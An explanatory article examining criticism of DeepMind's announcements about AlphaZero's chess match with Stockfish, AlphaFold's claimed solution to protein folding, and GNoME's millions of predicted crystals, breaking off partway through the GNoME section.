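# Criticism of DeepMind's research announcements: AlphaZero, AlphaFold and GNoME

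## How does DeepMind announce its results, and was AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish fair?

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory based in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and named the combined laboratory Google DeepMind. Three of its results were disputed for years: the chess victory of its program AlphaZero, the description of its program AlphaFold as a solution to protein folding, and the millions of new materials it credited to a system called GNoME.

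DeepMind may publish a result as an announcement, a preprint or a peer-reviewed paper, and often uses more than one of these. An announcement is a blog post or press release that DeepMind's staff write for journalists and the general public, and nobody outside has to check it first. A preprint is a full scientific paper that researchers post online before any outside review. Specialists can read the methods and object to them, but by then the result is already public. Before a journal publishes a peer-reviewed paper, the editors send it to outside specialists, who can ask for more experiments or more careful wording but seldom repeat the experiments.

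Critics of such results may dispute the result itself (the program did not do what its makers reported), the test conditions (it did, but against a handicapped opponent) or the wording (the numbers are right, but the claim based on them is too broad). Answering one of these complaints does not answer the others. In AlphaZero's case, hardly anyone disputed the result. Critics objected to the conditions and, to a lesser degree, the wording.

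### How the 2017 result came out

On 5 December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues posted a preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reporting that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Hassabis presented the work the same week at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AlphaZero's 'alien' superhuman-level program masters chess in 24 hours* (2017).

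DeepMind does not seem to have announced AlphaZero on its blog in 2017. Its listing of posts for October to December of that year has no entry on the program. DeepMind's *2017* (2017), a review of the year dated 21 December, covers the earlier Go program AlphaGo Zero but not AlphaZero. The blog covered AlphaZero a year later, when the journal *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper. Criticism of the 2017 match therefore concerns a preprint, a conference talk and the news coverage.

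That coverage was excited. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Klein told Chess.com readers that chess had changed forever. DeepMind declined to comment to Klein, saying the paper was under review. It gave the same reason to The Register, whose article *Checkmate* was sceptical about the match conditions.

### How the two programs played

AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and a neural network whose parameters were random. For any position the network gives a probability for each possible move, together with a number v, its estimate of the final result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). AlphaZero then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many simulated lines of play, 800 per move during training. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has so far visited little. The visit counts at the end form a new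 set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess, p. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The term with the logarithm pulls the network's move probabilities towards those found by the search, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing large. The improved network then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for nine hours and 44 million games of chess. They generated the games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, and trained the network on 64 second-generation TPUs.

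Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). In 2017 it scored a position by adding up hand-written features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a tuned weight. Its alpha-beta search looked ahead on the assumption that each side would choose its best reply, and it skipped any branch it could prove worse than one already examined. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

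The match consisted of 100 games from the normal starting position, with one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them as White, drew 72 and lost none. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish 8 ran on ordinary processors with 64 threads, or parallel streams of computation, and a 1 GB hash table. The table stores Stockfish's analysis of positions so that the engine need not repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. When the table is full, new entries overwrite old ones.

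The preprint also included 100-game matches from each of the 12 most popular human openings, though these matches attracted less attention. AlphaZero won 290 of those 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24, so its unbeaten record holds only for games from the starting position.

### The objections

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, made the most detailed complaint. In a statement that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*, he called the results by themselves "not particularly meaningful". He objected to the fixed minute per move, the small hash table, the year-old version of Stockfish, and a thread count at which nobody had seriously tested the program. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. Romstad also thought that AlphaZero could have played better with more work, and he found the contrast between two such different programs more interesting than the score.

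The preprint is hardest to defend on its time control. Stockfish's developers had put much effort into code that decides when a position deserves extra thought, and a fixed minute per move makes that code useless. Silver and colleagues wrote that they chose their settings "to correspond with computer chess tournament conditions". But the 2016 TCEC final gave each engine three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, as passages from the *Science* supplement in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) show. The fixed minute also applied to AlphaZero, but AlphaZero had less to lose because its time management was crude even in the later match. It is unknown how many Elo points Stockfish lost against AlphaZero because of the rule.

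Hobbyists tested the hash table setting at home. One contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* called the table's 1 GB size "a pretty serious error". At 70 million positions a second and ten bytes an entry, Stockfish would overwrite the table in little more than a second, but it had up to a minute to think. Mark Watkins, who posted as BB+ in the thread *Alpha Zero*, agreed that the setting looked dubious, but guessed that it weakened Stockfish by less than the gap in strength between the two programs.

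The measurements mostly support him. In *AlphaZero Chess test*, Lejeune quoted an experiment by forum member fastgm, who played Stockfish 8 with a 16 GB hash table against Stockfish 8 with a 512 MB one, using 31 threads and one minute a move. The version with the larger table won three games, lost one and drew 96, an advantage of about 7 Elo points, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Another member objected that fastgm's machine was slower than DeepMind's, so 512 MB filled up less quickly on it, and proposed 256 MB as a fairer comparison.

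Hair, also in *AlphaZero Chess test*, played more games with much smaller hash tables. Over 1,000 games at one second a move, Stockfish with a 64 MB table beat Stockfish with a 1 MB table by about 21 Elo points. With a normal clock, the advantage was about 28. Hair ran these tests because another member had reported that a fixed time per move wrecked Stockfish's search, based on 200 games in which the effect of hash size changed sharply with the time control. Hair could not reproduce that change. However, his tests do not settle whether a fixed time per move weakens Stockfish, because both copies played under the same time control in each test.

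In the thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, Kai Laskos tested Stockfish at a fixed search depth with hash tables of 1 MB and 128 MB. The larger table scored 516.5 points out of 1,000, worth about 11 Elo, and reached that depth in about 20% less time. After a further test at three seconds a move, Laskos wrote that the effect was "much higher than I expected". He also started a thread called *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, where he conceded that Romstad's objections had some merit. A contributor to the first thread, who had guessed that going from 1 GB to 32 GB would add 25 Elo, passed on an estimate by the programmer H. G. Muller of only 7.5. None of these tests reproduced the match conditions of 64 threads and 70 million positions a second, but most of the figures lie between 7 and 30 Elo, while AlphaZero's lead was about 100.

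Stockfish's lack of an opening book, a stored list of good first moves, may have mattered more. The preprint lists an opening book among the parts of a typical chess program, but its match settings don't mention one. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Klein that the match was "dishonest" for this reason, though he thought a book would have changed only the margin, not the winner. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival engine Komodo, pointed out that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book through self-play, so the match would have been fairer if Stockfish had had one too.

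Chess for All Ages reprinted an exchange that gives a rough idea of how much an opening book helps. A questioner told Matthew Lai of DeepMind that an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero was at least 50 Elo points weaker against Stockfish 8 at short time controls when Stockfish had a book. Lai agreed that a book helps quite a bit in fast games, but doubted that it would matter much at the longer time controls DeepMind used in 2018. One minute a move falls between the two.

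The complaint about hardware confused the computing power used to train AlphaZero with the power it used to play. Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. "Supercomputer" is a fair description of the training hardware, which included thousands of TPUs, but AlphaZero used only four during the match. Stockfish had 64 threads, far more than a laptop offered. José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master quoted by The Register, calculated that the headline four hours of training would have taken about two years on a single TPU. Romstad called the four-hour figure "highly misleading" on similar grounds, which is a reasonable complaint about wording. The figure also came from test games at one second a move, while the program that played the 100-game match had trained for nine hours.

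AlphaZero and Stockfish cannot play on exactly equal hardware. TPUs are built for neural networks and would be of little use to the 2017 version of Stockfish, while AlphaZero would run very slowly on ordinary processors. Kaufman wanted to know how strong AlphaZero would be on a home computer, but DeepMind published no answer.

Camacho Collados also objected that DeepMind published ten of the 100 games, all of them AlphaZero wins, and no code. Scientific papers usually include cases where a system does badly, but outsiders had no drawn games to study.

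### The rerun in *Science*

A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a new match. The journal had accepted the work after months of revisions, according to VentureBeat (2018). DeepMind announced the results at the same time in a blog post, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The technical settings, listed on the Chess Programming Wiki, followed those of the 2016 TCEC final.

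| | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of points | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo difference | about 100 | about 52 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
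| Endgame tables | none listed | all positions with up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's chips | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Games published | 10 | 210, including 100 from set openings |

The Elo difference in the table follows from the share of points p that the stronger player scores:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A draw counts as half a point. In 2017 AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, which gave it 64 points out of 100. That is 1.78 times Stockfish's score and corresponds to an Elo rating difference of 100. In 2018 it won 155 games and drew 839, for 574.5 points out of 1,000. The ratio was 1.35 and the rating difference 52, about half as large as in 2017.

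Chance is unlikely to account for the whole fall in AlphaZero's lead. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% range is about 68 to 134 Elo points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second. The true ranges are probably wider, because two engines that start from the same position may repeat themselves. But the matches differed in the clock, the hash table, the number of threads and the endgame tables, so the fall can't be attributed to any single change. Longer thinking time also tends to produce more draws, which by itself narrows Elo differences. Romstad's forecast was right in one respect, as the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%.

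ChessBase, a chess software company with a news site, gave a different figure for the rerun, +104 Elo, and called the result roughly the same as before. But a 104-point Elo lead would require a score of about 645 out of 1,000, and AlphaZero scored 574.5. That score implies a lead of about 52 Elo, half the published figure, so ChessBase may have made a calculation error. Its article also gives the size of the 2017 hash table as 32 MB, while the preprint gives 1 GB.

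DeepMind ran extra matches that answer some of the other objections. AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, which answers the complaint about the year-old program. It also beat Brainfish, a variant of Stockfish with a strong opening book. Lai said DeepMind chose Brainfish because Stockfish itself had generated the book, so nobody could accuse DeepMind of picking a bad one. AlphaZero also won from the set of openings that TCEC used in 2016, although McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, noted that it looked vulnerable when it played them as Black.

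In handicap matches, according to McGourty, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time but lost with a thirtieth. Giving a program a tenth of the time is much like running it on a machine a tenth as fast, so a moderate advantage in hardware cannot explain the victory. Silver and colleagues compared one first-generation TPU to an NVIDIA Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy, and ChessBase estimated that a $1,200 card performed about as well. Four of those cards would make an expensive computer for a chess player, but not a supercomputer.

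The new match was open to fewer objections than the old one, and McGourty thought the evidence conclusive. But Silver and colleagues claimed slightly more than the match had shown when they wrote that AlphaZero became "the strongest player in history" for each game. In chess, they had tested it against versions of Stockfish from early 2018 or before, and by December the developers had released Stockfish 10. Kaufman thought AlphaZero would probably lose to that version under TCEC conditions.

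### Leela Chess Zero and later engines

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the best outside check on its method is a copy. Romstad had suggested in his statement that volunteers with a large network of computers might be able to build one. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project led by Stockfish developer Gary Linscott, released its first version on 9 January 2018. It follows the published description of AlphaZero and uses volunteers' computers to generate the self-play games.

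Thirteen months later Leela, which learned chess by self-play, met Stockfish, the best conventional engine, in the final of TCEC's 14th season. Leela lost by one point, 49.5 to 50.5, with nine wins, ten losses and 81 draws. DeepMind was not involved in the match. The close result makes it hard to argue that AlphaZero only looked strong because its opponent was handicapped. It also suggests that the margin between the two approaches was modest.

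Later in 2019, Leela went unbeaten through TCEC's top division and defeated Stockfish in their games there, according to Sadler's *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*. But another neural-network engine, AllieStein, qualified for the final against Stockfish, which won by 14 wins to 5, with 81 draws. TCEC's organisers also faced a problem that had troubled DeepMind's critics, because the engines ran on different kinds of machine. Haworth and Hernandez reported that the organisers gave conventional and neural-network engines separate routes to the top division for the season that began in January 2020.

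In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced much of its handwritten scoring with NNUE, a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors, but kept the alpha-beta search. The new Stockfish beat Leela 54.5 to 45.5 in the TCEC final that autumn and 53 to 47 in the next one. Silver and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that their results cast doubt on the supposed superiority of alpha-beta search in chess. Later engines have supported their case for neural networks much better than their doubts about alpha-beta search.

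DeepMind's wider scientific claim was that one method, given only the rules, had mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). That claim depends less on the exact margin against Stockfish, and it has held up. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong.

Stockfish is again the leading chess engine. It has won every main TCEC and Chess.com engine championship since 2020, according to the reference article *Stockfish (chess)*, and in June 2026 it was the strongest engine on ordinary processors, with an estimated rating of 3653. Its developers released version 18 in January 2026. Volunteers are also still developing Leela. AlphaZero never entered a public championship, so it can be ranked only by the games that DeepMind chose to publish.

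## Did AlphaFold solve protein folding?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Experimentalists can determine the shape by X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) or cryo-electron microscopy, but a single structure can take years. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the amino acids should be enough to fix the shape. Computational biologists have tried ever since to calculate the shape from the order, a task called structure prediction. In November 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did this far more accurately than any earlier method. While AlphaZero's critics had complained mainly about the conditions of the match, most of AlphaFold's critics accepted the result but objected to calling it a "solution".

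### What DeepMind wrote

DeepMind's blog post of 30 November 2020 was titled "AlphaFold: a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". DeepMind attributed this judgment to the organisers of CASP, the biennial blind test of structure prediction methods, writing in the first paragraph that AlphaFold "has been recognised as a solution to this grand challenge". The same paragraph defined the "protein folding problem" as "Figuring out what shapes proteins fold into". That definition covers structure prediction but not the physical process by which a chain reaches its shape.

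The rest of the post could easily lead a reader to conclude that DeepMind had explained how proteins fold. DeepMind cited Levinthal's paradox to show why nobody can find the right shape by trying them all: a typical protein has perhaps 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds. The paradox is also the best-known puzzle about the folding process, which AlphaFold does not simulate. Earlier in the post, DeepMind had quoted John Moult, CASP's co-founder and chair, who described the problem as "how do proteins fold up".

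Near the end, DeepMind admitted that some predicted structures would be imperfect. It said researchers still had to learn how several proteins join into complexes, how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and how to work out the position of every side chain, the part of an amino acid that sticks out from the protein's backbone.

CASP's organisers attached a condition that DeepMind left out of the title and first paragraph of its announcement. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), their overview of the 2020 round, CASP14, called the results a solution to the classical problem "at least for single proteins". In late 2020 Moult said, "In some sense, the problem is solved" (quoted in Nature's *After AlphaFold*, 2022). The condition matters because most proteins do not work as single chains, as Kryshtafovych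 and colleagues pointed out.

Journalists tended to drop both the attribution and the definition. MIT Technology Review's headline was *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). The New York Times reported that DeepMind's researchers "say they have solved" the problem, according to ASCP's news digest *Artificial Intelligence Researchers At DeepMind Claim They Have Solved "Protein Folding Problem"* (2020). Callaway wrote more cautiously of a "gargantuan leap" in Nature's *'It will change everything'* (2020).

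Some scientists, like the headlines, said that protein folding was solved. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at the California Institute of Technology, thought the folding problem was not well defined. In tweets that Business Insider (2020) collected, he objected to biologists "who ought to know better" announcing that it was solved, though he wrote that he didn't mind Google's hype.

### How AlphaFold 2 works and what CASP14 measured

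AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for proteins related to its target and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together across the related proteins, the amino acids there are probably in contact in the folded structure. The network gives some sequences more weight than others, estimates distances between amino acids, and uses those estimates to adjust the weights, over many rounds. It then converts the result into coordinates for the atoms. DeepMind trained the whole network on about 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, so that training adjusted every step to make the final structure more accurate. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

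CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures experimentalists have just solved or are about to solve, and keep those structures secret. They send the sequences to teams, who normally have three weeks to return predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing who made them. In 2020, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions.

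The main measure is the Global Distance Test, or GDT. Assessors superimpose the predicted structure on the experimental one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid residue, the alpha carbon in the backbone. They count the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre, and an atom is one or two across). The score is the average of the four percentages:

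GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 80% of residues lie within 1 Å, 92% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all within 8 Å, the score is (80 + 92 + 98 + 100) / 4 = 92.5.

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones, which had no detectable similarity to known structures. DeepMind gave the average error as about 1.6 Å. Moult informally treated a score of around 90 as competitive with experiment, and about two-thirds of the targets passed that mark. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had served on the assessment team, put full experimental accuracy at scores above 95. AlphaFold's median was below that level, though they too described 92.4 as in the range of experimental structures.

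The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had not expected a result like this before the end of the decade. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) found that only five of AlphaFold's 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of the five were NMR structures, which may belong to floppy proteins without one definite shape, and three were parts of complexes, which AlphaFold did not attempt to model. He also reported that half the predictions were within 1.6 Å for the alpha carbons and within 2.1 Å for all atoms, including side chains. The 1.6 Å figure in DeepMind's post therefore seems to describe the backbone, which the post does not mention.

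The review *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (2025) distinguishes three questions that the phrase "protein folding" can cover: which structure a given sequence reaches, what path the chain takes and how it gets there fast enough, and which forces between atoms make that structure the stable one. For single proteins, CASP14 tested only the prediction of the final structure. Assessors compared finished coordinates, so a team could score 100 without explaining the path or the forces.

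### Was AlphaFold accurate enough?

The structural biologist Stephen Curry called AlphaFold 2 a big step forward but objected to the word "solved". Only two-thirds of its predictions had matched experiment, and he asked whether anyone would buy a satnav with that success rate. He deleted the comparison ten days later, on 12 December, acknowledging that GDT measures how close a prediction comes to the experimental structure. Most of the predictions in the other third were near misses. His other objection, which has held up better, was that drug designers need atomic positions to within about 0.3 Å, so an average error of 1.6 Å was about five times too large.

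Max Little, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, told Business Insider that success at CASP did not show how AlphaFold would cope with the variety of proteins in living organisms. Moult answered that CASP was "a scientific experiment" designed to come close to real conditions. AlQuraishi noted that the organisers look for difficult proteins, and that the 2020 targets were harder than those in the previous few rounds. But CASP can use only proteins whose structures experimentalists manage to determine. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) cited figures showing that AlphaFold predicts only 36% of the residues in human proteins with very high confidence, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*. Little's doubt was reasonable, but many of the remaining human residues probably belong to stretches with no fixed shape,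 which experiments would often not reveal either.

In August 2020, before the CASP14 assessors knew who had made the best predictions, one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". One target gave unusually direct evidence of AlphaFold's practical value. For almost a decade, Lupas's laboratory had failed to work out the structure of a cell-membrane receptor from X-ray data. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. The laboratory entered the receptor as a target and readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's models. Rival models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be used this way.

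The argument about accuracy resumed in February 2022, when Peter Moore, Wayne Hendrickson, Richard Henderson and Axel Brunger published the letter "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved" in *Science*. They argued that even AlphaFold's best predictions were only about as accurate as experimental structures at 4 Å resolution, which is coarse (a smaller number means finer detail). Thirteen days later the crystallographer John Helliwell replied with "The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues" in the newsletter of the International Union of Crystallography. He took AlphaFold's prediction for a human enzyme and refined it against 2 Å X-ray data from the same enzyme in sheep. The refined model's R factor, which measures the mismatch between a model and the data, was 21%, a typical value. He could also place a sulfate ion and water molecules without difficulty. He estimated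 that such a prediction would have saved him about a year of his doctorate in the 1970s.

Helliwell's test doesn't fully answer the objection. Refinement moves the atoms to fit the measurements, so a good result shows that the prediction was an excellent starting point, but Moore and his co-authors were discussing the accuracy of predictions before refinement. Helliwell also used only one protein, an old favourite of his. He agreed that AlphaFold did not predict the different shapes a protein takes as it works, and he concluded that "nothing is definitively solved", which is a milder claim than his title makes.

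### Does predicting the shape count as solving the problem?

Some objections would have applied even if AlphaFold's predictions had been perfectly accurate. Folding@home, a project directed by Greg Bowman, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. In *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance*, its response to the announcement, Folding@home congratulated DeepMind on structure prediction but pointed out that AlphaFold does not explain how a protein reaches its structure. Moore and his co-authors wanted predictions that start from physics and chemistry, not from patterns in known structures.

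Chen, Hassan and colleagues developed this argument in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, a 2022 opinion article in PNAS. AlphaFold learned from archived structures of proteins that had already folded, so it could pick up patterns in the results and bypass the folding process. They compared this to skipping to a film's last scene: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why". They also likened AlphaFold to Mendeleev's periodic table. The comparison is fair to both sides, since the table was a great discovery that chemists used successfully long before quantum mechanics explained it.

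Lupas and colleagues said that objections of this kind "boil down to semantics". They thought AlphaFold had solved the basic problem of deriving a protein's structure from its sequence, for most proteins with a fixed shape and provided it can consult the databases. They did not think it had solved the wider problem, which includes the steps by which a protein folds and how it changes when it interacts with its partners. They saw AlphaFold 2 as the first step on a new path towards those goals.

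AlQuraishi gave the most exact defence of "solution". He meant that AlphaFold could predict the lowest-energy structure of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time, if it had a list of related sequences. He excluded proteins that need a metal or other helper molecule, or that take shape only in a complex. He thought this was enough because nobody had known before 2020 whether the central problem could be solved at all. He considered most of the remaining work to be engineering, which would be long and perhaps very expensive but had a known route. The exception was the folding process, which he called a different and still open scientific problem. He also partly wished that DeepMind, CASP's organisers and he himself had never used the word "solution".

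The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* (Agard, Bowman and colleagues, 2022) declared structure prediction solved. Its second author is Greg Bowman, whose project had insisted that folding was unsolved. These positions are consistent because structure prediction concerns a protein's final structure, while folding concerns how the protein reaches it. DeepMind could have avoided much of the dispute by putting "structure prediction for single proteins" in its title.

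### Access to the code

Mike Thompson, a structural biologist at the University of California, called the idea that protein folding had been solved "laughable". He wrote that nobody in the field would care until DeepMind shared its code, according to Business Insider. Moult replied that sharing code had never been the norm and that he saw no reason to hold DeepMind to a higher standard. AlQuraishi, however, described DeepMind's 2020 conference talk as "almost entirely devoid of detail", whereas in 2018 the company had explained the first AlphaFold well enough for many groups to reproduce the results right away.

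DeepMind released the code in July 2021, alongside a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Critics made the same complaint in May 2024, when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. DeepMind released its code in November 2024.

### Later tests

CASP's organisers had suggested that some AlphaFold models were probably more accurate than the experimental structures used to judge them. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this against 102 electron density maps, which crystallographers calculate from X-ray data to show where the atoms in a crystal lie. The team had derived these maps using AlphaFold predictions but not the published structures, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

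The published structures still fitted the maps far better, with an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. Bending each prediction to remove large-scale distortion raised the predictions' average only to 0.67. Since proteins are flexible, Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how much two crystal structures of the same protein differ when the molecules pack together differently.

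| | AlphaFold compared with the published structure | Two crystal structures of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone difference | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Alpha carbons more than 2 Å apart | 10%, where AlphaFold had very high confidence | 5% |
| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the X-ray data | 7% | 2% |

Flexibility therefore explains only some of AlphaFold's errors. The 10% figure matters most to users because it covers the residues that AlphaFold marks as most reliable. Even there, the median error was 0.6 Å, twice the margin that Curry wanted for drug design. The sample could bias the results in either direction. Terwilliger and colleagues chose structures that had been relatively hard to determine, but 86% of the residues had very high confidence scores, far more than in human proteins generally. They recommended treating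 predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking important details by experiment. Experimentalists already use them this way. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes crystal structures that researchers solved with AlphaFold models after every model based on the Protein Data Bank had failed.

There is less evidence that such programs have learned the physics of folding. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) argues that they have not. *3 = 1 + 2* (Zhou, Litfin and Zhan, 2023) argues that AlphaFold 2 solved the problem of predicting one structure from many related sequences, but that predicting a real protein's structure and movements from a single sequence remained the "holy grail". *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) found a similar dependence on data in general-purpose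 coding agents, which predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. This is only indirect evidence about AlphaFold, which was not one of the agents tested.

Protein movement is also a problem for AlphaFold, which was built to predict one structure per sequence. Some proteins switch between two different folds in response to signals in the cell, and Chen and colleagues noted that AlphaFold 2 has trouble with them. *Fold-switching proteins* (2025) reports that experimenters have characterised nearly 100 of these proteins, and estimates that up to 4% of the proteins in the Protein Data Bank may switch. That is a small share, but disordered proteins, which have no single stable structure, pose a similar difficulty. The review *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* (2026) describes structure prediction as "largely addressed"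 and how proteins fold as the field's growing concern.

### The Nobel Prize and the latest CASP rounds

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction". *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025) repeats this wording. The Nobel committee's citation does not call their work a solution to protein folding.

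CASP's assessors have also become slightly more cautious. After the 2024 round, CASP16, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues) called the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved" (a domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit). Teams had found the right fold for every target, but they still had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular local structure and chains that change shape when they meet another chain. In July 2025, Moult told the news site STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year, according to a forum post by boboviz (2025). The gift came more than four years after CASP14, so it casts no doubt on the 2020 verdict.

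The conference for the latest round, CASP17, was due to begin on 30 November 2026 (CASP, 2026). That day, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of the resulting structures. Mao and Yang gave rankings without accuracy scores, so their report does not show how far the accuracy of predictions for complexes has caught up with that for single proteins.

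## Did GNoME discover millions of new materials?

On 29 November 2023 Google DeepMind announced "the discovery of 2.2 million new crystals". *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) presented the result on the company's blog, and *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described the work in *Nature* the same day. The crystals came from GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a system that predicts which arrangements of atoms will be stable. Laboratories had made only a few hundred of them. Much of the argument has been about the words "discovered", "new" and "materials", as it was about "solution" with AlphaFold, but chemists also doubted many of the predictions.

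### How GNoME worked

Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, can estimate a crystal's energy and therefore whether it is stable. DFT is too slow to run on billions of candidates, so DeepMind used a neural network to choose which ones to test with it.

Merchant and colleagues generated candidates in two ways. They took known crystals and replaced some or all of the atoms of one element with another, which gave more than a billion possibilities. They also started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each formula the network rated as promising.

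The network treats a crystal as a graph in which each atom is a node and a link joins any two atoms less than 4 Å apart. Each node starts with a list of numbers that represents its element. The network updates each list several times using the lists of neighbouring nodes, then uses the result to predict the crystal's total energy. Merchant and colleagues started with about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, an open database of calculated structures run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ran DFT on the candidates with the best predictions, added the results to the training data and retrained the network, completing this cycle six times.

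The network's average error in predicting energy fell from 21 to 11 millielectronvolts per atom. Its hit rate, the share of chosen candidates that DFT calculations confirmed as stable, rose from under 6% to over 80% for candidates with a known structure, and from under 3% to 33% for those with only a formula. The hit rate measures how well the network predicts the results of another calculation, not how often a chemist could make the crystal.

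### What "stable" means

A compound is stable in this sense if it can't lower its energy by decomposing into other compounds. To test this, researchers compare its energy with that of the best mixture of other known compounds that has the same overall composition x:

ΔE = E(x) − min Σ λᵢE(xᵢ)

The fractions λᵢ of the compounds in the mixture add up to one. If ΔE is positive, the compound should in principle decompose. The compounds for which no mixture has a lower energy form the convex hull, the lower edge of a graph of energy against composition.

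Suppose chemists know only one compound of elements A and B, AB, whose energy is −0.50 eV per atom relative to the pure elements. A mixture of A and AB with the composition A₃B has an energy of −0.25. If a search finds a compound A₃B at −0.30, its energy is lower than the mixture's, so it joins the hull. Suppose the same search also finds A₂B at −0.35. That is lower than the best mixture of A and AB, at −0.33, but higher than the best mixture of AB and the new A₃B, at −0.37. A₂B is therefore below the old hull but above the new one, and GNoME's headline figure of 2.2 million includes crystals like it.

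### From 2.2 million to 184

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Structures below the hull calculated from earlier databases |
| 381,000 | Structures on the new hull, after GNoME's finds had competed with one another |
| 736 | Structures that match a crystal already made in a laboratory |
| 184 | Those among the 736 that were new discoveries since the project began |

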